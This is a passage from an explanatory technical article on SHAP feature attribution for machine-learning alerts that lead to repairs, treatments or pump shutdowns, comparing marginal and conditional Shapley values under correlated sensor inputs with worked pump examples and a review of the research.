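# Feature attribution for AI decisions that trigger physical interventions, and its limits under correlated inputs

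## Alerts, physical interventions and feature attributions

Feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs. Each input gets a number, positive if the input raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. Software usually draws these numbers as a bar chart, with the longest bar at the top.

Some predictions trigger a physical intervention, such as a repair, a shutdown, a change of settings or a treatment. For example, a mechanic opens a pump because a risk score rose, or an insulin pump stops delivering because a glucose forecast fell. People responsible for such actions use the bar chart of feature attributions to decide where to look and what to change. But readings from the same equipment tend to rise and fall together, and when two inputs carry nearly the same information, there is more than one defensible way to split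 the credit between them. The chart doesn't show which split its maker chose.

### From sensor to action

The ISO standard *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2007) divides the path from sensor signals to maintenance advice into six blocks. Data acquisition turns sensor signals into digital readings. Data manipulation filters them and computes summaries, such as the average vibration over a minute. State detection compares the results with normal limits, health assessment diagnoses what is wrong, prognostic assessment estimates how long the machine will last, and advisory generation produces a recommendation. MIMOSA's *Open System Architecture for Condition-Based Maintenance*, a software specification for the same six blocks, is designed partly to let vendors supply them separately. The model that produces a score and the processing that feeds it may therefore come from different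 companies.

A machine-learning model can do the work of several of these blocks. It outputs a score, such as a probability of failure or a distance from normal behaviour, and the system raises an alert when the score crosses a threshold that someone has set. ISO's chain ends at the recommendation, and a person or a controller carries out the physical intervention afterwards.

ISO also excludes from its scope the effect of errors from poor calibration, noise and rounding as they spread from block to block, although it asks that early blocks label their output good, bad or undetermined. This omission matters for explanations because feature attribution doesn't check whether the model's inputs are accurate, so a reading from a badly calibrated sensor can receive the largest attribution.

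*Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) describes a project on gas compressors by Steurtewagen and colleagues. The team collected sensor data and reports on past faults. They trained a fault detector with XGBoost, software that combines many small decision trees, and used the attribution method SHAP to find which inputs mattered to its output. Then they checked those inputs against the fault reports. An engineer sees the alert and the inputs behind it, and decides whether to open the machine.

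Manufacturing has similar chains. Cummins and colleagues surveyed 102 studies, found that SHAP was by far the most used method, and listed applications to steel rolling, plastic extruders and semiconductors. An extruder melts plastic and pushes it through a die. A model could use barrel temperature, melt pressure and screw speed to score the risk of a fault. If the score rose above a threshold, the line operator would slow the screw or stop the line. On a more automated line, a controller could change the screw speed without waiting for the operator.

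Both arrangements are well documented in medicine. COMPOSER is a deep-learning model that uses live health-record data to score a patient's risk of sepsis, a dysregulated response to infection. In two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health, its alerts go to a nurse, who decides whether to tell a physician, who decides whether to treat. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. In over half of the responses, the nurse said they would notify a physician immediately. In-hospital mortality among sepsis patients was 9.5% in the five months after launch, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model projected from earlier data. This was a before-and-after study with no randomised control group, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The study estimated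 the effect of the alert as a whole and did not separately measure the effect of any explanation that might accompany it.

COMPOSER's scale runs from 0 to 11. A later study of the score, *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, labelled sepsis "probable" at scores of 6 or higher and "possible" below 6. A patient whose score rises from 5.9 to 6.1 has hardly changed but is relabelled from "possible" to "probable" sepsis.

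In an insulin pump with predictive low-glucose suspend, the controller itself stops insulin delivery. According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, the MiniMed 640G usually suspends background insulin when sensor glucose is less than 70 mg/dL above the user's low limit and the algorithm forecasts that it will be only 20 mg/dL above that limit within 30 minutes. If the user does nothing, delivery resumes within two hours. The evidence on such pumps is stronger than that on most alerts. The review *Utility and precision evidence of technology* found 11 studies of pumps that suspend insulin at low or falling glucose, ten of them randomised trials, with 1,130 participants in all.

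How an explanation can be used also depends on whether a person or a controller acts. A nurse could read a bar chart of feature attributions before calling the physician. When a controller stops an insulin pump, nobody reads the chart first, so the attribution can only help people who review the controller afterwards.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

The obvious attribution method for a linear model, multiplying each input by its coefficient, implicitly compares each input with zero. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that zero is often an arbitrary point on a scale. In one of their examples, a model has height, weight and gender as inputs. Swapping which gender is coded as 0 leaves every prediction unchanged but moves the attribution for gender from 0 to −10. Switching a temperature input from Celsius to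 kelvin would cause the same problem.

Every attribution needs background data, the reference cases the prediction is compared with. These might be last month's readings from healthy pumps, or the whole training set. The choice determines the question being answered, and "Why did this pump score higher than a healthy pump?" can have a different answer from "Why did it score higher than the average pump on this site?"

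An attribution also requires a rule, called the value function, for assigning a prediction when only some inputs are known, since most models cannot run with missing inputs. One simple version fills in the missing inputs from a single reference case. Several other versions exist, and they give different results when inputs are correlated.

Given a value function, the Shapley value of an input is its average added contribution over all orders in which the inputs can be revealed to the model. As a formula:

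$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of input $i$, $N$ is the set of all inputs, and $d$ is the number of inputs in $N$. The sum runs over every set $S$ of inputs that leaves out $i$, including the empty set, and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$. The value function $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known, and $S\cup\{i\}$ is $S$ with $i$ added. An exclamation mark denotes a factorial, such as $3! = 3\times2\times1 = 6$, and $0! = 1$.

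Chen and colleagues use a company as an analogy. The inputs are employees, $v(S)$ is the profit on a day when only the employees in $S$ come to work, and the square bracket is the extra profit when $i$ joins them. The fraction is a weight, equal to the share of the $d!$ possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when $i$ comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases in which only one other input comes before it, and 1/3 when $i$ comes last. These weights add to 1, as they should in an average.

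A two-input case from Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is small enough to work by hand. The model multiplies its inputs, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, and the case to explain is (1, 1). To give it a physical reading, let $x_1=1$ mean that a pump is running and $x_2=1$ that its outlet valve is closed. The score is 1 only when both hold. Take a stopped pump with an open valve, (0, 0), as the reference. Then $v(\varnothing)=0$ with nothing known, $v(\{1\})=f(1,0)=0$, $v(\{2\})=f(0,1)=0$, and $v(\{1,2\})=f(1,1)=1$. There are two orders:

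| Order of revealing | Added by $x_1$ | Added by $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the model, case and score stay the same but the reference changes to a running pump with an open valve, (1, 0), the Shapley values become 0 for the pump and 1 for the valve. Revealing that the pump is running adds nothing in either order, because the reference pump was running too. Revealing that the valve is closed adds 1 in both orders. Neither this answer nor the previous one is a mistake, because they compare the pump with different references.

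The case for this particular average rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the prediction with nothing known.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set of other inputs get equal contributions.
- Dummy: an input that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each input's contribution to it is the sum of its contributions to those two.

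Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. (Some texts count three. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, for example, folds the dummy rule into efficiency.) *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that the axioms apply to the value function, not the model. "Never adds anything" means that the input never changes $v$, so whether an input the model doesn't use gets zero depends on how the value function fills in missing inputs.

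Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in a 1951 memorandum and published it in a 1953 paper as a way to share the gains of a cooperative game among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to model predictions under the name SHAP and showed that several earlier explanation methods belong to the same family of additive methods.

SHAP now refers to both a family of methods and the software that implements them. Most of the methods are approximations, because the exact formula needs a value for each of the $2^d$ subsets of $d$ inputs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 inputs. A compressor with 40 sensors would need about a trillion values.

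### Three claims from one bar chart

Suppose the longest bar in the chart beside a pump alert is labeled "bearing vibration". Readers can take this to support three claims, each true under different conditions.

One claim is about the model, that this input moved the score. It can be true even if the sensor has come loose and the reading is wrong, because it concerns only how the software used the number. It justifies actions on the software and its data. An engineer might check the sensor and its wiring, correct a false reading and score the pump again, or report a fault in the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes a comparable case, in which applicants want to know why a model made its prediction about them and may want to change that prediction.

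The further claim that a reading is informative about failure is a claim about the data. It depends on how readings and failures are related in the records, so it may be true of an input that the model never uses. If bearing and casing vibration rise together before failures, both are informative, whichever one a model relies on. This is a reason to inspect the bearing first, to order a second test, or to keep a sensor that someone proposed to remove. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* uses the example of gene-activity measurements, where the purpose is scientific discovery and the model is only a means to it.

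The claim about the machine is that changing the highlighted input will prevent the failure. Only this claim justifies a repair or a change of settings based on the chart, and it needs evidence that the chart does not contain. For example, a technician who clamps a stiffener to the casing will lower the casing vibration and the score of any model that uses that reading, but the bearing will still be just as worn.

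*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Scott Lundberg and colleagues, warns against treating feature attributions as causal effects. Lundberg introduced SHAP with Su-In Lee. The article simulates customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, and SHAP shows that reporting more bugs raises the predicted chance of renewal. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal; heavy users both report more bugs and renew more often. The attribution describes the model correctly, but a company that added bugs to increase renewals would lose customers.

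Confusing the claims has worse consequences when the action is more drastic. Checking a sensor takes minutes and usually does no harm. Removing an engine from the wing is expensive, and a mechanic who replaces the wrong part may return the machine to service with the fault still in it.

### Why readings from one machine move together

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) treats correlated inputs as the normal case in realistic data. On physical equipment, these correlations have at least four causes, with different implications for someone about to act.

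The simplest source of correlated inputs is repeated measurement. Plants fit two or three temperature probes to a critical point so that one can fail safely, and an accelerometer on a pump's casing picks up much of the same vibration as one on the bearing, after it has travelled through some metal. The readings differ by noise and small physical effects. Because the sensors are measuring the same event, it makes limited sense to ask which of them "caused" an alert.

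A shared cause can also make physically distinct quantities correlate. When a pump works harder, its motor current, oil temperature and vibration all rise, but cooling the oil would not reduce the current. Similarly, a hot day can warm every component on the site. The shared cause may be missing from the data, like heavy users' need for the product in the subscription example.

Control loops produce odder patterns, because a controller deliberately links what it measures to what it does. Insulin lowers glucose, but in the records of a pump that suspends delivery when glucose is about to fall too far, low insulin will tend to go with low glucose. A reader who took this correlation for the effect of insulin would conclude that insulin raises glucose. A good controller can also mask a fault in the readings of the obvious sensor. If a cooling valve opens whenever oil temperature passes 60 °C,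 the temperature record stays flat while a bearing overheats, and the evidence shows up in the valve position.

Engineers make some inputs dependent on each other by adding derived quantities. They compute hydraulic power from flow and pressure, or a ten-minute average from the raw signal, and give the model both the original values and the result. The dependence can then be exact. Changing the power while holding flow and pressure fixed creates an off-manifold input, a combination of values that the real system never or hardly ever produces. On monitored equipment, however, a combination that is rare in the records of healthy pumps, such as a shaking bearing in a quiet casing, might indicate a broken mounting or a dead sensor and so be worth an alert.

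### A pump with two vibration sensors

A small invented example illustrates these problems with numbers. A pump has three inputs: bearing vibration $x_1$, casing vibration $x_2$ and load $x_3$. Each is standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a value of 2 is two standard deviations above the mean. The two vibrations have a correlation of 0.9, and load is independent of both.

Two models score the risk of failure:

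- Model A: $2x_1 + x_3$
- Model B: $2x_2 + x_3$

Model A ignores the casing sensor and model B ignores the bearing sensor. Real training can produce such a pair. Dillon and colleagues explain that regularised training, which penalises complexity, tends to rely on one input where several carry the same information. The difference would be hard to detect from the scores, because both average 0 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, and they are correlated at 0.92 across many pumps.

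The alert concerns a pump with $x=(2, 2, 1)$. Both vibrations are high and the load is somewhat above normal. The combination is not unusual, because for jointly normal readings with a bearing vibration of 2, the expected casing vibration is 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Model A gives $2\times2+1=5$, and model B also gives 5. Both models therefore raise the same alert at any threshold below 5, and the mechanic has to decide whether to open the bearing housing or check the casing mounts first.

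## Choosing what an absent input means in a Shapley value

The Shapley formula divides the alerted pump's score of 5 among its readings of (2, 2, 1). This requires a value for every subset of the readings, including the case where casing vibration is 2 and nothing else is known. Two rules are commonly used to fill in the other readings. When readings are correlated, the two rules produce different charts from the same model and pump.

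### Two ways to fill in a missing reading

The marginal value function fills in the missing readings from background data without regard to the known ones:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the alerted pump's known readings, $\bar S$ for the set of missing inputs, and $X_{\bar S}$ for their values in a randomly chosen background pump. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the background pumps. For each background pump, the software overwrites the known inputs with the alerted pump's readings and runs the model on the resulting row. It then averages the scores. If only bearing vibration is known, every background pump gets the alerted pump's bearing vibration of 2 and keeps its own casing vibration and load.

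The conditional value function fills in the missing readings with values that are likely given the known ones:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

This averages over pumps whose bearing vibration really is 2, and most of those have a shaking casing too.

The names vary. Many papers call marginal values "interventional", although nobody touches the machine, and conditional values "observational". Others write "off-manifold" and "on-manifold".

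When the inputs are independent, the two versions agree. The bearing reading then carries no information about the casing, so a bearing vibration of 2 doesn't change which casing values are likely, and both formulas average over the same cases. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* checks this with the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ and the case (1, 1, 1). With independent inputs that average zero, both versions give (1, 2, 3). When the inputs are correlated, the conditional version shares credit between them.

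A chart labeled "SHAP" may show either the conditional or the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, assumes independent inputs to keep the calculation feasible. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that this assumption amounts to using the marginal version, which they consider the right one anyway.

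### The pump's attributions under each rule

In a linear model, the marginal calculation replaces input $i$'s average $\mu_i$ with its actual reading $x_i$ when the input is revealed. This changes the score by $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the model's weight on that input. The change is the same whatever else is known, so it equals the input's marginal Shapley value. All averages in the example are 0, so model A's values are 2 × 2 = 4 for bearing vibration, 0 × 2 = 0 for casing vibration and 1 × 1 = 1 for load. Model B's values, in the same order, are 0, 4 and 1.

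The conditional calculation needs the correlation $\rho$ between the two vibrations. For standardised, jointly normal readings, the expected value of one vibration is $\rho$ times the other. Load is independent of both and adds 1 whenever it is revealed, so it can be left aside. The four remaining values are:

$$\begin{aligned}
v(\varnothing)&=0\\
v(\{1\})&=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2\rho x_1\\
v(\{2\})&=\beta_2x_2+\beta_1\rho x_2\\
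v(\{1,2\})&=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2
\end{aligned}$$

Averaging what $x_1$ adds over the two orders gives a formula that also appears in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]=\beta_1x_1+\tfrac12\rho\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2)$$

Swapping the subscripts gives $\phi_2$. For model A, $\beta_1=2$, $\beta_2=0$, $\rho=0.9$ and both vibrations are 2, so $\phi_1=4+0.45\times(0-4)=2.2$ and $\phi_2=0+0.45\times(4-0)=1.8$. The two orders show where the 1.8 comes from:

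| Order of revealing (model A) | Added by bearing vibration | Added by casing vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing, then casing | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Casing, then bearing | 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 | 3.6 − 0 = 3.6 |
| Average (conditional Shapley value) | 2.2 | 1.8 |

When the casing reading comes first, it raises the expected bearing vibration from 0 to 1.8, and model A doubles that to 3.6. The bearing reading then adds only 0.4.

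The full results for bearing vibration, casing vibration and load are:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, $2x_1+x_3$ | (4, 0, 1) | (2.2, 1.8, 1) |
| Model B, $2x_2+x_3$ | (0, 4, 1) | (1.8, 2.2, 1) |

Each row of attributions adds up to 5. A mechanic who follows the marginal charts would inspect the bearing under model A and the casing under model B. The conditional charts are nearly the same for both models. If the correlation were exactly 1, they would be identical, at (2, 2, 1), because the two models would give every real pump the same score.

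### Credit for a sensor the model doesn't use

An obvious objection to the conditional chart for model A is that it assigns 1.8 to casing vibration, which the model ignores. A technician who recalibrated the casing sensor because of this bar would find the score unchanged.

Janzing and colleagues give a simple example. Two inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match, and the model returns $x_1$. The conditional Shapley value of the unused $x_2$ is $x_1/2-1/4$, which is 1/4 when $x_1$ is 1 and −1/4 when it is 0. Because this value is never zero, a reader who expects unused inputs to get zero will wrongly conclude that the model uses $x_2$.

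The same thing happens with real data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* fits a linear model to a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index is not among the model's inputs, yet it receives conditional credit when the analyst adds it to the list of inputs to explain, and the relative importance of the other inputs falls. This can be useful if, for example, a company removes a sensitive attribute from a model but leaves close substitutes in, because conditional values could reveal that the predictions still follow that attribute.

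The dependence on the list of inputs is harder to defend. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding an exact copy of one input changes the conditional values of the others. Suppose the site records the casing accelerometer on a second channel, which model A also ignores. Bearing vibration now adds 4 in only a third of the orders, those where it comes before both casing channels, and 0.4 in the rest. Its conditional value falls from 2.2 to 1.6. Each casing channel gets 1.2, so together they get 2.4, more than the bearing, although neither the pump nor the model has changed. The marginal values remain 4 for the bearing and 0 for each casing channel.

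### Querying pumps that don't exist

Marginal values have a different problem. To find the score when only bearing vibration is known, the software combines a bearing reading of 2 with casing readings from the whole fleet. Real pumps with that bearing reading have a casing vibration near 1.8 (standard deviation 0.44), and only about 17% of the fleet's casing readings fall within two standard deviations of 1.8. The other 83% produce off-manifold inputs. A typical one pairs a badly shaking bearing with average casing vibration, which is more than four standard deviations below what the bearing reading implies.

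Models A and B are linear everywhere, so these strange rows cause no problems. Model C is identical to model A except that it adds 10 points whenever bearing vibration exceeds casing vibration by more than 1.5, which happens on about 4 real pumps in 10,000. Almost every score stays the same, including the 5 for the alerted pump. But in the marginal calculation, the gap exceeds 1.5 in 69% of the rows that combine a bearing vibration of 2 with a random casing reading. The marginal values change from (4, 0, 1) to about (7.5, −3.5, 1), while the conditional values stay at about (2.2, 1.8, 1).

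Whether −3.5 is misleading depends on why those 10 points are there. If the supplier added them to catch broken mountings, the bar is informative, because a quiet casing would have raised the score. If they are an accident of training, the bar describes behaviour that operators will almost never encounter. Flexible models can easily produce such accidents because no training data constrains them in that region. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider this garbage-in-garbage-out problem the clearest reason to avoid marginal values.

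Off-manifold queries also let someone hide what a model does. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, devised models that discriminate on a protected attribute when given realistic inputs but not when given the unrealistic ones that Kernel SHAP generates. The resulting explanations make the models look fair because they depend heavily on the outputs for unrealistic inputs. Similarly, a supplier could sell a plant a risk model that scores real pumps by age alone but produces a chart attributing the scores mostly to vibration and temperature.

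Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. The marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, but the conditional values were nearly the same for both models. The zero correctly reflects that the new model no longer responds to the sex input, but its predictions can still differ between men and women because other inputs can act as proxies for sex.

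### The dispute over which version is right

Janzing and colleagues base their case for marginal values on a distinction between a real quantity and the number that reaches the software. Bearing and casing vibration are linked by metal. The two numbers in the model's input row are not, and an engineer can overwrite one and leave the other alone. An attribution for the model concerns the effect of setting those numbers. Since setting one leaves the rest as they were, the missing inputs should keep their usual distribution. In Judea Pearl's notation for causal effects, where $do(\cdot)$ means setting a variable from outside:

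$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The argument assumes only that a program's inputs determine its output. Because it uses no knowledge of how the pump works, it supports no conclusion about the pump.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, defend the conditional version on different grounds. The conditional average has the smallest expected squared error of any guess at the model's prediction based only on the known readings. If "the prediction when only some inputs are known" means the best available guess, ignoring the link between the two vibrations throws away information.

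Both papers support their positions with simulations, but these can't show which Shapley value to choose, because each paper measures error against the value it favors. Janzing and colleagues ran linear models a thousand times and measured how far each version fell from the true contribution, which they took to be the weight times the input's distance from its average. That is the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal version was bound to have the smaller error. Aas and colleagues took the exact conditional value as the truth, so Kernel SHAP was bound to do worse once the inputs were correlated. The experiments are still good tests of how accurately software estimates a chosen quantity.

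Frye and colleagues tested explanations against a known correct answer, in a setup that resembles condition monitoring. They simulated 10,000 cases with 20 inputs, each a noisy reading of the same hidden state. In 1% of the cases, the first five inputs followed the opposite state. An isolation forest, a tree-based anomaly detector, found all of these outliers. An explanation counted as correct if the five deviating inputs received the five largest Shapley values. Marginal explanations failed a quarter of the time with very little noise and two-thirds of the time at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

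The failures occur because filling in readings at random breaks the agreement among healthy sensors, so the marginal calculation creates its own outliers. This is strong evidence against using marginal values to find the sensor that deviates from the rest, but weaker evidence that they misdescribe the detector, which may well respond to the fabricated rows as the attribution implies.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and is fundamentally flawed. With two inputs, the conditional values equal the average of two causal accounts, one in which $x_1$ drives $x_2$ and one in which $x_2$ drives $x_1$. In the pump, the order "casing, then bearing" would correspond to a casing that shakes the bearing. This is a good argument against reading the 1.8 as a causal effect. But a conditional average can also serve as a forecast. Someone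 who hears the casing rattle has reason to expect that the bearing is shaking, without believing that the casing is the cause.

Kumar and colleagues reject both versions as general measures of importance and call the choice a catch-22. Conditional values require a model of how all the inputs are related and a decision about which inputs count, while marginal values depend on rows the model was never trained for. They also raise objections that apply even when the inputs are independent. If a score is the product of several inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share, however much larger one of them is. If the score is $2-(x-1)^2$ and $x$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a case with $x=1$ has a Shapley value of 2, yet raising or lowering $x$ reduces the score. A large positive Shapley value therefore can't be used to decide whether to raise or lower an input,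 even when it is calculated correctly.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the right version depends on the use. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by each version of the Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time, up to ten. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This is close to true by definition, because in a linear model an input's marginal value is exactly the change in the score (here the log odds of default) from setting that input to its average. The experiment confirms what marginal values measure, but no real applicant changed anything.

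In the more informative biological experiment, the researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a regularised linear model that tends to rely on one input from a correlated group. Ranking genes by average conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal value. However, marginal values did about as well after the researchers switched to Elastic Net, whose penalty lets correlated inputs share the weight. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. The ranking averaged over many patients, so the result is little evidence of how reliable a single chart would be.

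The best-supported position is that the choice between conditional and marginal values depends on the use. The tests with an external standard favour conditional values when the standard is a fact about the data, such as which sensors deviate or which genes matter. Janzing and colleagues' argument favours marginal values when the question is what the software does with a number, and neither result applies to the other question.

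### Estimating conditional values

The formula for conditional values requires the distribution of the missing readings given the known ones, for every subset of inputs. The pump example assumes this distribution is known, but on real equipment someone has to estimate it, and errors in the estimate lead to errors in the attribution. If an analyst estimated the correlation between the vibrations at 0.8 instead of 0.9, model A's conditional values would be (2.4, 1.6, 1).

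Aas and colleagues propose several estimators. The simplest treats all inputs as jointly normal. With $\mu$ for the averages and $\Sigma$ for the table of variances and covariances, the expected missing readings are

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}\mid x_S]=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S)$$

When bearing vibration is 2, this gives $0+0.9\times1\times(2-0)=1.8$ for casing vibration. A second estimator, the Gaussian copula, keeps each input's own distribution and uses the normal assumption only for the links between inputs. A third, which doesn't assume normality, weights every row of the training data by its similarity to the known readings and takes the missing values from the weighted rows. The user sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If it falls too slowly, all rows count nearly equally and the result approaches the marginal value.

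These estimators are much more accurate than Kernel SHAP when the inputs are strongly dependent. In one simulation by Aas and colleagues, with ten skewed inputs and an XGBoost model, the average error against the exact conditional values was 1.18 for Kernel SHAP, 0.38 for the normal estimator and 0.31 for the similar-rows estimator. The lowest error, 0.20, came from using similar rows when at most three inputs were known and the normal estimator otherwise. Similar rows become harder to find as the number of known inputs grows.

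The choice can reverse an input's apparent effect. Aas and colleagues also explained a mortgage-default model with 28 inputs. For one customer, their best estimator showed a group of related inputs raising the predicted risk more than any other group, while Kernel SHAP showed the same group lowering it the most. No exact values exist for real data, so their preference for the first result rests on the simulations.

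Frye and colleagues offer two methods for larger problems. One trains a generative model to produce plausible missing values. The other trains a second network to predict the value function directly from partial inputs, which is more stable but less flexible. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that such a network is even harder to train than the model being explained.

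Analysts estimate the relations between inputs mostly from records of healthy machines, but a fault may change those relations. A loose mounting, for example, could weaken the link between bearing and casing vibration. The estimated conditional values would then reflect readings typical of a pump with a sound mounting, and would be least reliable for faulty pumps, where explanations are most needed.

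### What TreeSHAP computes

TreeSHAP is a fast SHAP algorithm for models built from decision trees, including XGBoost models like the gas-compressor fault detector. Its marginal mode, which the SHAP library calls "interventional", runs background cases through the trees as described above. The other mode, path-dependent, needs no background data. When a tree splits on an absent input, this mode follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way.

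The path-dependent mode is often described as conditional, and Kumar and colleagues classify it that way, but it captures only part of the dependence between inputs. Suppose a tree first tests whether bearing vibration exceeds 1 and then, for pumps where it does, tests whether casing vibration exceeds 1. If only the bearing reading of 2 is known, the algorithm uses the pumps that reached the second test, about 73% of which have a casing vibration above 1. The correct figure for a bearing vibration of exactly 2 is 97%, so the algorithm captures much of the correlation. If only the casing reading of 2 is known, the algorithm weights the first test by the whole fleet, in which 16% of pumps have a bearing vibration above 1. The correct figure for a casing vibration of exactly 2 is again 97%. The attribution therefore depends on which sensor the tree tests first.

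Measurements support this. In the ten-input simulation by Aas and colleagues, TreeSHAP's average error against the conditional values was 1.18, the same as Kernel SHAP's. Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP roughly follows the marginal values but gives more credit to the most predictive input, because trees tend to split on it early. A tree version of model A would never split on casing vibration, so the path-dependent mode would give that input zero, although its conditional value is 1.8.

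The library's default has changed. Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that its tree explainer had moved to the marginal definition. Recent releases default to the marginal mode if the user supplies background data and to the path-dependent mode if not. Two engineers can therefore get different charts from the same model if only one of them supplies background data, so it is safer to set the mode explicitly.

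### Restricting queries to plausible inputs

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fills in missing readings as the marginal version does, then discards every row outside a region $\mathcal Z$ of plausible inputs:

$$v_{\mathcal Z}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in\mathcal Z\bigr]$$

The user can define $\mathcal Z$ by how common a combination is in the data, or by training a classifier to separate real rows from scrambled ones. The calculation never uses rows outside $\mathcal Z$, so the model's behavior there cannot affect the attribution.

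In the pump example, let $\mathcal Z$ contain all pumps whose two vibrations differ by less than 1.5. This covers 99.9% of real pumps. Models A and C then have the same attributions, about (2.9, 1.1, 1), so the hidden 10-point rule no longer distorts the chart. But casing vibration still gets 1.1, although neither model gives it any weight within $\mathcal Z$, because fixing the casing reading at 2 excludes low bearing readings and so raises the average bearing reading. A tighter region, with differences below 0.9, covers 96% of pumps and gives model A about (2.4, 1.6, 1), close to the conditional answer.

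Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between protection from off-manifold behaviour and an accurate account of what the model uses. They tested it on a model that uses only one of two inputs, which are correlated at 0.85. ManifoldShap ranked the unused input higher in 4% of cases, compared with over 30% for conditional values. When they changed the model outside the plausible region, ManifoldShap ranked the unused input higher in about 10% of cases, and the unrestricted version did so in more than half.

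They also followed Slack and colleagues' setup with data on 6,172 criminal defendants. Their classifier used only race on realistic inputs and switched to two irrelevant columns on unrealistic ones. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first. Marginal values ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. Conditional values did too, because the columns were correlated with race. The test favoured ManifoldShap because the researchers used the same estimated region to build the deceptive classifier and to explain it. A plant checking a supplier's model would have to guess where the deception starts.

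### Which version for which claim

A claim that an input moved the score should rest on marginal values. For model A these are (4, 0, 1), so an engineer who suspects a false reading would be right to check the bearing sensor and its wiring. The chart should come with its background data and the share of queried rows that resemble no real machine. If that share is large and the model isn't linear, it helps to check the values against a second calculation restricted to plausible inputs. A big difference between the two results, as with model C, means the chart depends heavily on how the model treats unusual combinations of inputs, and someone should find out whether that behaviour is deliberate. Marginal values alone are not enough to audit a model whose supplier has a reason to conceal something.

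To claim that a reading is informative about failure, an analyst needs conditional values, or marginal values from a model trained to share weight among correlated inputs. Either way, the model has to be good. Frye and colleagues prove that conditional values come to reflect each input's power to predict the outcome as the model approaches the true probabilities, but their result gives no such assurance for a poor model. The analyst should also fix the list of inputs before looking at the results, since adding a duplicate channel can change how the inputs rank. Where several sensors measure the same thing, reporting one figure for the group avoids much of this problem.

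Neither version supports the claim that changing the highlighted input will prevent the failure. Causal Shapley values address this more directly, but they need a causal graph that somebody has to justify. For the alerted pump, all four sets of attributions give vibration 4 of the 5 points and load 1, which is a reason to investigate vibration first. The attributions don't distinguish a worn bearing from a loose casing mount, so the mechanic should inspect both before replacing either.

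## What other attribution methods do with correlated inputs

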